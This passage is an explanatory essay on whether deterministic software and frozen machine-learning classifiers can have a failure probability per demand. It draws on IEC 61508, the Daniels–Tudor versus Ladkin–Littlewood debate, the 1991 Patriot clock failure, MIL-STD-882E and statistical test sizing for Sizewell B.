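# Does a deterministic machine-learning component have a failure probability?

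## What deterministic, systematic and random failure mean

A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same complete input, which includes whatever the component has stored from earlier use. Most control software behaves this way. A learned component is software whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers fitted to data. It is also deterministic if its makers freeze the weights before delivery. Engineers usually express a part's reliability as a failure probability, but they have disputed for about fifty years whether deterministic software can have one. The dispute now includes the classifiers and controllers inside weapons.

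Suppose a supplier offers an image classifier with "a 1 per cent failure rate". A tester shows it a photograph of a truck under a camouflage net, and it labels the truck a bus. It will make the same mistake every time the tester loads that file, yet it may never fail on a photograph of the same truck without the net. No random process inside the classifier makes it fail one time in a hundred, so it is not obvious what the 1 per cent describes.

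### From input to output

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. The classifier multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a fixed curve, and repeats this layer by layer until it has one score for each label. It outputs the label with the highest score. Training commonly involves chance, because engineers start from random weights and shuffle the examples, but this randomness ends once the weights are frozen. Apart from small run-to-run differences in some processors' arithmetic, the model is then a function in the mathematical sense, with one output for each input.

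A second function follows from this one, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) define it for any deterministic program in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The second function is 1 for an input if the program's output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The inputs with the value 0 make up the failure region. The photograph of the netted truck is in the classifier's failure region and will stay there until somebody changes the weights.

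### Demands and starting states

A trial, or demand, is one defined occasion on which the component must respond. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, describes a trial as having three parts: a starting state, a triggering input, and an outcome that is either success or failure. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It starts with all its memory at zero, a signal line stays high for a set time, and the device either issues the shutdown command or does not.

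The starting state belongs in the definition because the same trigger can lead to success from one state and failure from another. Ladkin imagines a program with a one-byte counter, which can hold values only up to 255. A run that starts with the counter at zero succeeds, but a run that starts at 255 always fails because the counter overflows at the next step. Someone who saw only the trigger would think the program erratic, but its behavior is regular once the counter's starting value is treated as part of the input.

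A Patriot air-defence battery failed in this way at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the 1991 Gulf War, when it did not track and intercept an incoming Scud missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blamed a software problem that made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. According to the GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a loss of precision in converting the time shifted the region where the radar looked for its target, in proportion to both the target's speed and the running time. Shortly after a restart, the error for the same Scud on the same path would have been much smaller. Running time was therefore part of the demand, even if nobody had listed it as an input.

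The complete input is larger still for a controller, which reads its sensors repeatedly. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, allow one input case to be a whole sequence of readings, so a program that reads two variables in each of 100 cycles has an input case with 200 coordinates. They also count unusual conditions of the computer itself, such as an overload, as part of the input. This keeps the component formally deterministic, but the fuller the description of the input, the less often exactly the same input recurs, so it can be strictly true that a component always fails on an input that occurs only once. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, thinks it very unlikely that an operating system ever meets the same sequence of inputs twice between switching on and switching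 off.

### A worn bearing and a coding error

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sorts failures into two classes in IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can remove it.

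Bearings are an example of random hardware failure. Two bearings from the same batch, under the same load, wear out after different numbers of hours. Nobody can predict exactly when either will fail, but the maker can predict fairly well how many in a thousand will fail within a year, and replacing a failed bearing fixes the problem. By contrast, suppose a programmer types "greater than" where the design called for "greater than or equal to", so that a cooling valve stays shut when the temperature is exactly at its limit. Every copy of the program has this error from the first day, replacing the computer doesn't remove it, and a tester can produce the failure at will by holding the temperature at the limit.

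The standard has no third class, so the misread truck is a systematic failure. It is an unusual one because no line of the program is wrong. The flaw is in the weights, and the fix is more training or different data. The failing inputs are also distributed differently. The programmer's error affects one temperature, which a reviewer could find by reading the code. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that classifiers can change their label when someone alters a picture very slightly, so a failing picture may have neighbours on which the output is right. Digital systems in general share some of this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that such systems fail under particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical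 part fails from too much of some identifiable stress.

The terms "random" and "systematic" are misleading. In the standard, "random" means "that your kit breaks", as Ladkin puts it, rather than what a statistician means by the word. In Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 guidelines, "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not the pattern of failures seen by a user who doesn't know which inputs are coming. The IEC notes that engineers cannot accurately quantify systematic failures because the events leading to them are hard to predict. That is a claim about what engineers can find out, and it does not follow from determinism alone.

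### The failure probability per demand

The quantity at stake needs one more ingredient, the operational profile. This is the probability distribution of the demands that the component meets in a stated use: how often each input, with its starting state, turns up. The failure probability per demand is then the probability that a demand drawn from the operational profile falls in the failure region. The nuclear literature abbreviates it to pfd; Zhao and colleagues, who adapt it to classifiers, call theirs the probability of misclassification per input. When the inputs are discrete, as they are in any digital computer, the formula is a sum over all inputs x:

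pfd = Σ I(x) · Op(x)

Here I(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input. The component determines I, and the way it is used determines Op.

To illustrate the sum, suppose a classifier can receive only ten pictures and mislabels two of them. One copy monitors traffic on road A, and an identical copy monitors road B, which runs past an army depot and carries few coaches.

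| Picture | Label | Probability on road A | Probability on road B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car by day | right | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Van by day | right | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Truck by day | right | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Coach by day | right | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| Car by night | right | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Van by night | right | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Tractor | right | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Truck by night | right | 0.020 | 0.020 |
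| Truck under a net | wrong | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| Truck in heavy snow | wrong | 0.002 | 0.002 |

On road A the failure probability per demand is 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010, which is the supplier's 1 per cent. In 10,000 demands we would expect about 100 failures, some 80 on the netted truck and 20 on the truck in snow. The classifier fails every time it is shown either of those pictures. On road B the failure probability is 0.120 + 0.002 = 0.122, or about 12 per cent, although the weights and the failure region are the same as on road A. Counting the pictures the classifier fails on, without accounting for how likely each one is, gives two in ten, which is wrong for both roads.

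So the probability of failure per demand depends on both the component and how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary programs in 1993. They noted that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Nobody can write out such a table for a real classifier. There are more than 10^2466 possible greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the input space into small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often demands land there and what fraction of them the model gets wrong. They then multiply the two estimates and add up the products. Their worked example needs 250 by 250 cells, even though each input is only a point in a square.

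### The Bernoulli process

The formula covers a single demand. To reason about a hundred demands, or to estimate the failure probability from tests, engineers usually assume that the demands form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each have two possible outcomes and the same failure probability. Ladkin (2017), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, explains this with an urn that holds one ball for each time the program met an input. Each ball is labelled with the input, and is white if the program succeeded and black if it failed. Because the program is deterministic, a ball's colour never changes. Only the draw from the urn is random. If each ball is put back and the urn is stirred before the next draw, the draws form a Bernoulli process.

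Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, state the two assumptions behind the model:

- The outcomes on successive demands are statistically independent, so that a failure now tells nothing about the next demand. On road A the chance of two failures in a row is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.
- The failure probability is constant from one demand to the next. A camera that somebody moves from road A to road B halfway through a trial breaks this assumption.

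Where both hold and p is the failure probability per demand, the chance that the first failure comes on demand number k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. The average wait for that failure is then 1/p demands, which is 100 on road A and about eight on road B. The wait varies widely, and on road A the chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure is about 37 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini find the assumptions reasonable for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands and the failure probability should stay roughly constant for some time. They do not claim that the assumptions always hold. When a camera takes thirty pictures a second of one netted truck, a second failure is close to certain after the first. This is positive dependence, in which failures come in clusters.

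For components that run continuously, the counterpart is a Poisson process, and the measure is a failure rate per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a digital controller that seems continuous actually samples its inputs hundreds of times a second, so the hourly rate is also based on discrete demands. In everyday use, "failure rate" covers both measures.

### Four positions

There are four answers to the puzzle of the truck. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, hold that software has no failure rate, because it does not corrode or tire, and that its reliability is either 1 or 0. Ladkin and Littlewood hold that the probability comes from the input stream, since nobody knows when an input from the failure region will arrive. A third view is that the probability measures an assessor's ignorance, or how strongly they should expect failure given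 the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini rely on this view when they treat p as an unknown number that tests allow inferences about. The fourth view, from machine learning, treats the failure probability as an ordinary error statistic, and Zhao and colleagues describe the usual accuracy test as an estimate of this kind, made on a test set.

The positions have different consequences for planning a trial or buying a weapon. They differ on whether successive demands in the field, or successive frames from one camera, are independent samples. They also differ on how to treat repeated tests and identical copies. A test team that runs one scenario fifty times has fifty replicates, but if the component receives exactly the same complete input each time, the last forty-nine results must match the first. A hundred munitions with the same weights have the same failure region, so an image that defeats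 one defeats every other that receives it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a hundred bearings each have a 1 per cent failure probability, about one would fail, whereas a hundred identical classifiers given the same image of a truck would either all fail or all work.

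## The case that software has no failure rate

Engineers who deny that software can have a failure rate usually start from how hardware gets one. An analyst lists the ways a pump can fail, takes a likelihood for each from the records of similar pumps, and combines them into one figure. Daniels and Tudor accept this for mechanical parts because each number reflects a physical process. Software has no such process, since it does not suffer "corrosion, fatigue, or fungus". Manufacturing does not make one copy differ from another, and any flaw is there from the first day. Mechanical engineers still want a number for the software in their analysis, but Daniels and Tudor admit that their own answer, 1 or 0, tends not to satisfy these engineers.

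In *What do we know about software reliability?*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Tudor (2020) wrote that software "has no wear out mechanism so software reliability is somewhat meaningless". He thought it better to give a reason for trusting a program than a number. British nuclear standards use failure numbers, but he thought these applied to whole systems and not to the software inside them.

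Daniels and Tudor also had a practical worry, because manufacturers were pressing aviation bodies to accept off-the-shelf software based on its service history. A failure rate calculated from past hours can make a clean record look like a guarantee about the next hour, and the paper's examples are meant to show how that guarantee fails.

### A counter, a calendar and a cluster of defects

The first program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter's maximum value is 65,535, and the next increment resets it to zero, which makes the program give a wrong answer. The program therefore works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the 65,536th.

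An annex to IEC 61508 lists how many failure-free demands a program needs to qualify for each of four safety integrity levels. For level 3, the second highest, the figure is 46,000. If the failure probability per demand were one in 10,000, the chance of 46,000 clean demands in a row would be about 1 per cent, so an assessor who sees that many can be 99 per cent confident that the probability is below one in 10,000. The counter program would qualify for level 3, yet it would be certain to fail nearly 20,000 runs later.

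Ladkin replies that Daniels and Tudor never said what a trial was. They refer to the probability of success "every time the software is executed", but the starting state of their program changes with each run. One repair is to reset the memory to zero before every run, as programmers normally do for a function of this kind, so that the counter never reaches its limit. The other is to treat the counter's value as part of the input, as with Ladkin's one-byte counter. The 65,535 clean runs then covered every possible starting value except the one that fails. Over a long period of service the program fails on average once in 65,536 runs. That average is valid, but it doesn't show when the failure will occur, which the counter determines exactly.

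The second program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Daniels and Tudor write that those hours would have given "a high degree of confidence" that the software was correct. Ladkin cannot see where such confidence would come from. The date is an input to this program, and the test included none of the dates the program will meet in future service. No statistical method supports a conclusion about inputs of a kind nobody has sampled, and Littlewood and Strigini call drawing one a textbook mistake.

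The hours are also weak evidence under the usual formula. If the failure rate is constant, 35,040 hours without a failure justify 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one failure in 11,700 hours. The same annex requires three million hours at that confidence for its lowest level of continuous operation. The program actually failed on one day in four years, or about once in 35,000 hours, so the statistical claim would have been true, but it could not have identified the day.

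A tester who knows that the date matters can set the computer's clock forward and try other dates. Ladkin describes another common remedy, which is to separate the part of the program that depends on the date and check it by analysis instead of running it. Both remedies work only if somebody knows that the date is an input, and here Ladkin's reply is weaker. He recounts an experiment in which a team jammed satellite navigation in the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said the radar did not use satellite navigation, but a small component inside it turned out to take its timing from the satellites. Ladkin treats unrecognised inputs as a practical problem that every evaluation has to deal with. An opponent can fairly answer that nobody can ever show that the list of inputs is complete.

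The third argument is that defects cluster in a few components. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80 per cent of the components had no defects. On that pattern, if a program has ten components and ten defects, two components most likely hold all ten. A tester who finds one defect should therefore expect more in the same component, and Daniels and Tudor know of no reliability model that allows for this.

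Ladkin says he does not see how clustering is relevant, and he is right on the narrow point. Five defects in an unused feature add nothing to the failure probability per demand, while one defect in a feature that runs every minute may account for nearly all of it. Daniels and Tudor come close to conceding this when they write that defect density is a fixed property of the software and that failures depend on how it interacts with its environment. Clustering does matter in another way, because Daniels and Tudor note that errors cluster at the limits of a parameter's range. Failing inputs therefore tend to lie close together, and a system that drifts into such an area may fail several times before it drifts out.

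They add hidden features to the list. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that opened after a particular series of keystrokes, and an attacker can plant a trigger in the same way. Ladkin treats the keystrokes as one more input sequence, which the ordinary models already cover if it occurs at random. He accepts that modelling becomes difficult if it does not. This difficulty matters more for a weapon than for a spreadsheet, because an enemy who knows the trigger can choose when to use it.

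By the end of the exchange, the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Ladkin agrees that nobody should take numbers from the annex to IEC 61508 and apply them to a program without further thought. In his first reaction on the mailing list, he called the warning against misusing statistics apt (Ladkin, 2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*). But he rejects the step from "engineers often choose the wrong trial" to "no trial has a failure probability", which the examples do not support.

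### What the aviation and military standards rule out

Two important standards avoid failure rates for software. DO-178C, the guidance for software on civil aircraft, gives each program a level based on how serious its failure would be, and higher levels require more checks during development. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so a safety analyst may not convert the level into a number and use it like a hardware failure rate. The guidance also leaves out methods that predict reliability from such things as a program's structure, because its writers were not confident in the results at the time.

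The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, goes further. For most hazards, a programme assigns a severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability, from improbable to frequent, then looks up the level of risk in a matrix. Section 4.4 makes an exception for software, whose assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, engineers cannot derive it from historical data, and they cannot estimate software's reliability the way they estimate hardware's.

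In place of probability the standard puts the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. Control and severity together give an index from 1 to 5, and the index fixes the minimum work, which the standard calls the level of rigor. This is how it comes out where a failure could be catastrophic:

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can step in safely beforehand | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
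| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 | Same as category 1 |
| 3, redundant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent back-ups | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4, influential | Informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
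| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | 5 | None |

A programme that does not do the work for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme's manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal request for someone to accept the risk.

That wording dates from May 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a revision of 27 September 2023 as the active version of the standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the revision added requirements on reducing harm to civilians and made some smaller edits. Her list of changes does not include section 4.4. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition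 if the department decided to keep and revise it.

Neither standard supports the claim that software's reliability is 1 or 0. DO-178C rejects only the inference from a software level to a failure rate. The Department of Defense calls the probability hard to determine, which assumes that there is one. Both standards specify what engineers should do without a trustworthy number, but a level of rigor measures how much work went into a program, not how often it fails. Two programs with the same index and the same completed tasks get the same treatment even if one fails a hundred times as often.

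The remark about historical data is the most open to challenge. Ladkin describes a colleague's company that makes software-based sensors for industrial plants. The sensors have not failed for software reasons in decades, but the company designed them before IEC 61508 existed. As he reads that standard, they cannot go into a new safety-critical application unless the company rewrites the software by the prescribed process. The company would then be replacing code that has a long clean record with code that has almost no record. If past performance is not evidence of reliability, there is no way to explain what is wrong with that replacement.

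### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed much as the counter program does, because a number kept growing for as long as the machine ran. The Scud it missed hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer works out a patch of sky, the range gate, where the missile should appear next, and ignores everything outside it. The calculation uses the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection. According to the GAO, the system's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, and the computer had to convert that count using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost a little every time. The GAO's figures work out at about 95 billionths of a second for each tenth counted. After 100 hours the clock had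 counted 3.6 million tenths, and the loss had grown to a third of a second:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army's Patriot office told the GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half or more. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, and since the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50 per cent at about 20 hours. Until then, a battery could still track a Scud, though less well as the hours passed. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours.

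Suppose that ten batteries defend a region. Crews restart nine of them every ten hours and leave the tenth on for 100 hours. Scuds approach each battery equally often, at times unrelated to how long it has been running. The clock fault never defeats the first nine, and it defeats the tenth in 80 of its 100 hours. Across all ten batteries, the failure probability per demand is 8 per cent. That figure is correct, but no battery ever has an 8 per cent chance of failing, because at any moment each is either certain to lose the Scud through this fault or safe from it. A commander who knew only the 8 per cent might have asked for more launchers, when the solution was to restart the tenth battery, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

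The Patriot episode is the best evidence for Daniels and Tudor's complaint, though they do not use it. A single failure rate would have averaged over running time, the one variable that decided the outcome. But the episode also counts against their conclusion. The Patriot's reliability against this fault was 1 before about 20 hours and 0 afterwards, so labelling the software as a whole "1 or 0" would have been no more useful than the average. If running time is treated as part of the demand, each running time has its own failure probability, and the crews would have known from it what to do.

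Operational data also revealed the fault. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their measurements reached the Patriot office on 11 February 1991, two weeks before the attack. Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

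Running time did not have to be an input. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, takes up the computer scientist Martyn Thomas's question of why a system needs to count time over 100 hours to find out how far away a missile is. Ladkin concludes that there were two mistakes, using time since start-up and converting it poorly. Correcting either would have prevented the failure. His analysis assumes that an interceptor flew and missed, though his argument about the clock does not depend on this. The GAO found that the battery never engaged, and a Los Angeles Times news brief, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, also reported that the crew fired no Patriots.

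More rigour would have caught the fault only if somebody had written down how long the battery had to run. The Army designed the Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. Ladkin notes that the GAO does not say whether the requirements set any limit on running time. A reviewer who checked the program against a run of three or four hours would have found the range gate off by some 20 to 30 metres. The system loses a Scud at 137 metres, so the reviewer might reasonably have passed the program.

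### What there is to prove about a classifier

The alternative that Daniels and Tudor recommend also depends on written requirements. They want developers to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and to back the proof with testing and simulation. They point out that in nearly 30 years of airline service, no airliner had been lost while carrying passengers as a result of software written to DO-178B or its successor failing to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini object that this is itself a statistical argument.

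They also report a trial that Warwick University's manufacturing group ran in 2018. The organisers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions and had different people look for them using human review, a commercial checking tool, or Modelworks, a proof-based tool made by Tudor's own company. All three methods found all 48 errors. Modelworks also found one that nobody had planted, and worked 60 to 80 per cent faster. Because the three methods found almost the same number of errors, the trial is mainly evidence that proof saves time.

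In all the accidents Daniels and Tudor discuss, the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers could deploy only when both main landing-gear legs registered weight. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. They call requirements the weak link, but at least in these cases the faulty requirement was written down, and somebody could have read and corrected it.

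An image classifier has no such sentence. Its makers can write "label a picture 'truck' if it shows a truck", but a proof needs that condition stated in terms of the numbers that make up the picture. Nobody can state a rule for which grids of numbers show a truck. If somebody could, a programmer would write the rule as code, and there would be no need to train a classifier. The makers instead have a large set of pictures that people have labelled. A test run can show, without a proof, that the classifier labels those pictures correctly, but it can't show that the classifier will label the next one correctly.

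An engineer can still check that the program multiplies and adds correctly. For some networks, an engineer can also prove that no change below a stated size to the pixels of one particular photograph will change the label the network gives it. This proof is useful for images close to that photograph, but it doesn't resolve the case of the truck under the camouflage net.

MIL-STD-882E can be applied to a classifier up to a point, because the degree of control does not depend on how the software was made. A classifier that picks a target for a munition, with nobody able to intervene, falls into category 1. One that only marks possible trucks for an operator, who checks them by other means, probably falls into category 3 or 4. This sorting is sensible and needs no failure rate. But the category 1 classifier then needs an analysis of its requirements, design and code, and nobody can write the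 most important requirement in a checkable form. The people running an honest programme would have to record the analysis as incomplete and the risk as high, and somebody would have to decide whether to accept that risk. That decision seems hard to make sensibly without considering how often the classifier is wrong.

The rule that reliability is 1 or 0 doesn't help with that question. Every useful classifier makes some mistakes, so under this rule every one has a reliability of 0. A classifier that mislabels one truck in a hundred is rated the same as one that mislabels thirty in a hundred.

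One of Daniels and Tudor's cautions applies even more strongly to machine-learning components. They insist that a count of clean runs starts again whenever the software changes, unless there is a good argument that the change does not matter. After a small correction to an ordinary program, an engineer can often make that argument by pointing to the lines that changed. Retraining may change a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can point to the part that stayed the same. Test results from before retraining therefore describe a different component.

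### The exception for logic without memory

Daniels and Tudor make an exception to their critique for a software interlock built from pure logic with no stored state. They write that the assumption of a constant failure probability "might be warranted" there. An interlock is a safeguard that blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, it can keep a press from closing while its guard is open. Because this kind of interlock has no memory, earlier runs cannot affect later ones, so the argument from the counter does not apply.

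A classifier that handles one frame at a time fits that description. Its weights are frozen, and it keeps nothing from one frame to the next, not even a count. It also has no clock, so a leap day cannot make it fail the way it can with software that handles dates. By the paper's test, it has a better claim to a failure probability than most of the software discussed in the paper.

The exception is also more useful for the classifier than for the interlock. An interlock with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations. A tester can try them all and correct any failures, after which the reliability is 1 and nobody needs a failure rate. Nobody can test a classifier on every possible picture, so a failure rate is often the only summary available.

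A component with no memory stays constant, but the pictures it receives can still change. If a team tests a truck classifier from April to October, it collects seven months of results without a single truck in heavy snow. The first blizzard can then cause failures, as 29 February did in the calendar program, even though the classifier doesn't take the date as an input. The supplier's figure holds for the pictures of the test season, so a buyer has to ask what the test left out.

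The other qualification is that a weapon rarely contains a classifier on its own. The camera adjusts its exposure according to the previous frames, a tracker may combine several frames before it reports a truck, and a controller keeps a running estimate of its own position and speed. Each of these stores something, so the outcome of a demand can depend on what came before it, and the exception no longer covers the whole system. The Patriot is the better guide for such a system. Testers need to find out which stored quantities grow or drift with use, and to test at the values those quantities reach in service as well as just after a restart.

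## The case that the input stream supplies the probability

Littlewood, Strigini and Ladkin agree with Daniels and Tudor that a program does not wear out and that a failure repeats whenever exactly the same conditions recur. The two groups disagree about what this means for the program's user. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) set out the reasoning in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group on nuclear safety in Britain, partly for newcomers who wonder why a deterministic program needs probabilities.

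The program has a fixed failure region. Engineers understand the reactor's possible physical states well and know how often each occurs, but an operator cannot know which state the reactor will be in when it next needs shutting down, or whether that demand will fall inside the failure region. Failures therefore come at unpredictable times, even though each one has a definite cause, and a probability is the normal way to describe such events. Its value depends on both the program and the reactor, just as the earlier classifier's depended on both the classifier and the road.

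Littlewood and colleagues add a second uncertainty, which is that nobody knows which untried inputs would fail, since anybody who knew would correct the fault. The argument holds without this second point. Suppose a tester has found every picture that a truck classifier gets wrong, including any picture of a truck under a camouflage net, and the classifier goes into service anyway. The tester still doesn't know whether the next vehicle will be a netted truck. If one vehicle in 125 is, the chance of that failure on the next demand is 0.8 per cent, and further study of the classifier will not change it. Bayesian methods address the separate question of what to believe while the failure region is still unknown.

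A bearing's wear follows from its load, its lubrication and the flaws in its steel, but engineers still give bearings a failure rate because nobody can trace all of that in advance. An opponent who objects that the input stream is no more random than the program, because somebody decided to put a net on that truck, would have to object to failure rates for bearings too. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that reliability theory is as appropriate, or as inappropriate, for software as for hardware and human error. This comparison is a good answer to Daniels and Tudor, who accept failure rates for mechanical parts. However, the argument is useful in practice only if the input stream has stable frequencies, and the comparison does not show that every stream does.

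### Three scenes and two mixes

Suppose a classifier with frozen weights makes a mistake on 0.2 per cent of demands in clear scenes, 2 per cent when something partly hides the vehicle, and 10 per cent in smoke. Its owners first use it in a quiet area where nine scenes in ten are clear, then move it to an area with more cover and a lot of smoke.

| Scene | Error rate | Share of demands, quiet area | Contribution | Share of demands, smoky area | Contribution |
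|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 50% | 0.10% |
| Partly hidden | 2% | 9% | 0.18% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Smoke | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All scenes | | 100% | 0.46% | 100% | 2.70% |

The failure probability per demand rises from 0.46 to 2.7 per cent, although no weight has changed, and the average wait for a failure falls from about 217 demands to 37. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses the same sum for reactor protection systems, averaging the failure probabilities for the separate classes of demand, weighted by how often each class occurs. A technical report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also treats software reliability as depending on how the software is used, because a coolant leak and a burst steam-generator tube produce different input signals.

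The mix also determines which improvements are worth making. Retraining that halved the error rate in smoke would lower the overall error rate by 0.05 percentage points in the quiet area and by one point in the smoky one. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, popularised the operational profile for a similar purpose. He used it to give the most testing to the functions people use most.

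The error rate for each type of scene is also an average. The classifier always mislabels some of the partly hidden vehicles and always gets the others right, so the 2 per cent depends on how many of them are behind hedges and how many are under nets. If the new area has more nets, both the share of partly hidden vehicles and the classifier's error rate on them will change. A tester can divide the scenes more finely, but then has more frequencies to estimate.

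### How many clean demands are enough

Littlewood and Strigini give particular attention to a test with no failures, which is the best result a safety-critical system can have. The number of demands it needs follows from the Bernoulli process. Suppose a component is just bad enough to be unacceptable, with a failure probability p on each demand. The chance that it gets through one demand is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent demands is (1 − p)^n. The buyer wants this chance to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence required. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

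n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of one in a thousand and 99 per cent confidence, n is −4.605 divided by −0.0010005, which rounds up to 4,603 demands. The table's last column assumes five minutes per test, the average that Littlewood and colleagues give for the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence | Running time at 99% |
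|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 38 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent requires only about 50 per cent more tests, but claiming ten times the reliability requires ten times as many.

The 99 per cent means that a component with a failure probability of one in a thousand or worse would have at most a 1-in-100 chance of passing such a test. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it more loosely, as a 99-in-100 chance that the claim is true. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about how likely the component was to be that bad before the test.

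The table in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which Daniels and Tudor attacked, is based on the same arithmetic. It requires 46,000 failure-free demands for safety integrity level 3, which covers failure probabilities from one in 10,000 up to one in a thousand. That figure corresponds to the strict end of the band. Ladkin and Littlewood's version of the table has 4,600, which corresponds to the lenient end, a failure probability below one in a thousand.

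In a footnote to their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini correct the annex on a point that Daniels and Tudor had missed. They write that the annex presents two-sided confidence intervals when it should give only an upper limit, because a buyer wants to know only that the failure probability is below some value. If a tester split the permitted 1 per cent of error equally between two limits, the test for a failure probability of one in a thousand would need 5,296 demands instead of 4,603. But the annex's multipliers, as Ladkin and Littlewood give them, are 4.6 and 3, which are the one-sided values, so the correction seems to affect how the annex describes its figures, not how many demands a tester has to run.

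### What Sizewell B had to show

Sizewell B, in eastern England, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary protection system runs on computers and had a target failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and had a target of one in 10,000. The first target covers only failures to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards. Unnecessary shutdowns are also a safety problem, though a smaller one, so they fall under a separate requirement. The UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* records a minister's statement that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

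Tooley and Stokes (1992) describe the preparations in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*. Engineers planned to connect a representative set of the equipment to a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates, which would feed it signals as if it were in a working plant. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) explain in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* how testers make realistic demands for a system like this:

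- They list the events that could call for a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant, a pump failure or a control rod failure, and estimate how often each happens.
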